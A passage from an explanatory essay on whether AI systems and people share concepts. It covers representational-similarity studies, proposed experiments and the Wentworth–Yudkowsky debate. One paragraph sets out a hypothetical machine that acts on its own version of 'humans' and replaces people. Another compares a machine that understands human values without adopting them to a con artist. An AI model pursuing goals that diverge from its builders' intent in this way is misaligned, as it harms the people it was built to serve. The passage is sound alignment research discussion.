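A network's activity may rise for horses and also for cows seen in the dark. Deciding what that activity represents is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve it, so a high similarity score may reflect an accidental correlation that both networks picked up. For example, two networks could match perfectly because both track cages instead of the animals in them. Testing each network on an animal in an open field would help, because its behaviour would then depend on whether it tracks animals or cages.

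Physics may still be relevant. People mostly describe real things, and the bird studies suggest that the structure of the world shapes at least some human categories. A machine that copies "bird" from people may therefore be copying a natural summary indirectly. But it would copy "grue" just as readily if people used it, so its agreement with people about "bird" is very little evidence about why they have that concept.

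### Taking people out of the data

To separate the two explanations, researchers need learners whose data people did not describe, select or frame. Three kinds of comparison would help.

| Learner's data | What to expect if physics is the cause | What to expect if human data are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human sensors, such as radar in random places | Groups still resemble human ones | Groups depend mainly on the sensor |
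| Other scales, such as molecules or galaxies | Separate learners agree even where people have no everyday concepts | Little agreement, unless the data have a common human source |
| Simulated worlds with known summaries | Learners represent those summaries | No reason to favour those summaries |

Researchers have started on the first two. Duraphe and colleagues (2025) compared networks on images of galaxies and on the galaxies' spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength. Larger networks generally agreed more. But some of the networks had already been trained on ordinary photographs, so the comparison doesn't rule out human influence.

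Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty networks that predict the behaviour of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters and others as atoms in three dimensions. Their representations were very similar, and networks that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate. This is much better evidence for a physical cause than agreement about captions, because everyday language has no words for most of what these networks predict. However, scientists chose the molecules and the quantities to predict. On structures very different from the training data, nearly all the networks produced representations containing little information, so they had not learned a universal description of matter.

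Experiments in simulated worlds have given mixed results. For example, the networks learned ellipses or forces depending on how many past positions they could see. AlphaZero also learned without human examples, but humans invented the rules of chess, and those rules contain no noise.

All these experiments compare machines with each other or with a known answer. Researchers still need to compare people with a machine that did not learn from them. For example, they could put laser scanners in random places in several cities and forests, and train a network to predict later scans without labels. They could then give the network and people the same odd-one-out questions about trees, walls, dogs and puddles. If the network's choices matched people's about as well as a language model's do, copying from people could not explain the match. The scanners would still record things at roughly human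 size and speed, so extending the conclusion to very different minds would require testing other scales too.

### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree

Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into the internal terms of a powerful AI system. In his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he contrasts this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superhuman AI is very likely to kill everyone. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that this explains most of their differences about AI. He gives Yudkowsky's side of the question a 10–20% chance of being right.

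On Wentworth's account, if human concepts have no faithful translation in a machine, a machine built to keep humans around would act on its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fits that version but needs fewer resources. Even if a translation exists, it may be so long in the machine's terms that training would have to be extremely precise to instil it.

Yudkowsky's best-known statement looks too strong as a description of today's models. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He suspected that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see them. Today's models share broad categories with people, and a linear transformation can bring some of them closer still. But these models learned from people,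 and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with much more powerful systems.

His reply to Wentworth's essay is more moderate. He expects some overlap in the parts of a machine's thinking that only predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. One example is "easy to understand", because whether a proof is easy depends on who is reading it, and a machine that experiences nothing like effort may have no matching concept. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

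The argument that humans and machines share concepts because of physics is much better than the claim that everything in a machine is alien, and it fits the physics. A gear's speed is the same for every observer, so distant dials can all contain information about it. But a proof alone doesn't determine whether it is easy, just as an hour's work doesn't determine whether the pay for it is just.

One can reply, as Wentworth did about money, that a machine that has to predict people will need their concepts, however differently its own mind works. But a machine can predict what people value without having those values as goals, just as a con artist may understand his victim's hopes very well without wanting to fulfill them.

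Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed more about this last step, whether current training methods can reliably give a machine the goal its builders intend, even when it has a suitable concept. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect them to either. Their disagreement about concepts is therefore narrower than the essay's contrast suggests, and mostly concerns values and other reflective concepts. None of the studies of pictures, captions and household objects tested those.

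A third view is that powerful systems will converge on the same concepts, but that these concepts won't be human-compatible. Human concepts have to fit human memory and senses. Larger systems could keep more detail, and might all settle on the same finer summaries for the physical reasons Wentworth gives. People could then have the right broad categories but lack most of the distinctions the machines share.

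Two findings fit this view. Huh and colleagues found that vision networks became more alike as they became more capable, while Muttenthaler and colleagues found that larger networks agreed with people no better than smaller ones. This is only a hint, because the studies used different measures and size isn't the same as ability. A proper test would follow the same series of networks as they improved, measuring their agreement with one another and with people on the same objects. If the third view is right, agreement among the networks should keep rising after their agreement with people levels off or begins to fall.
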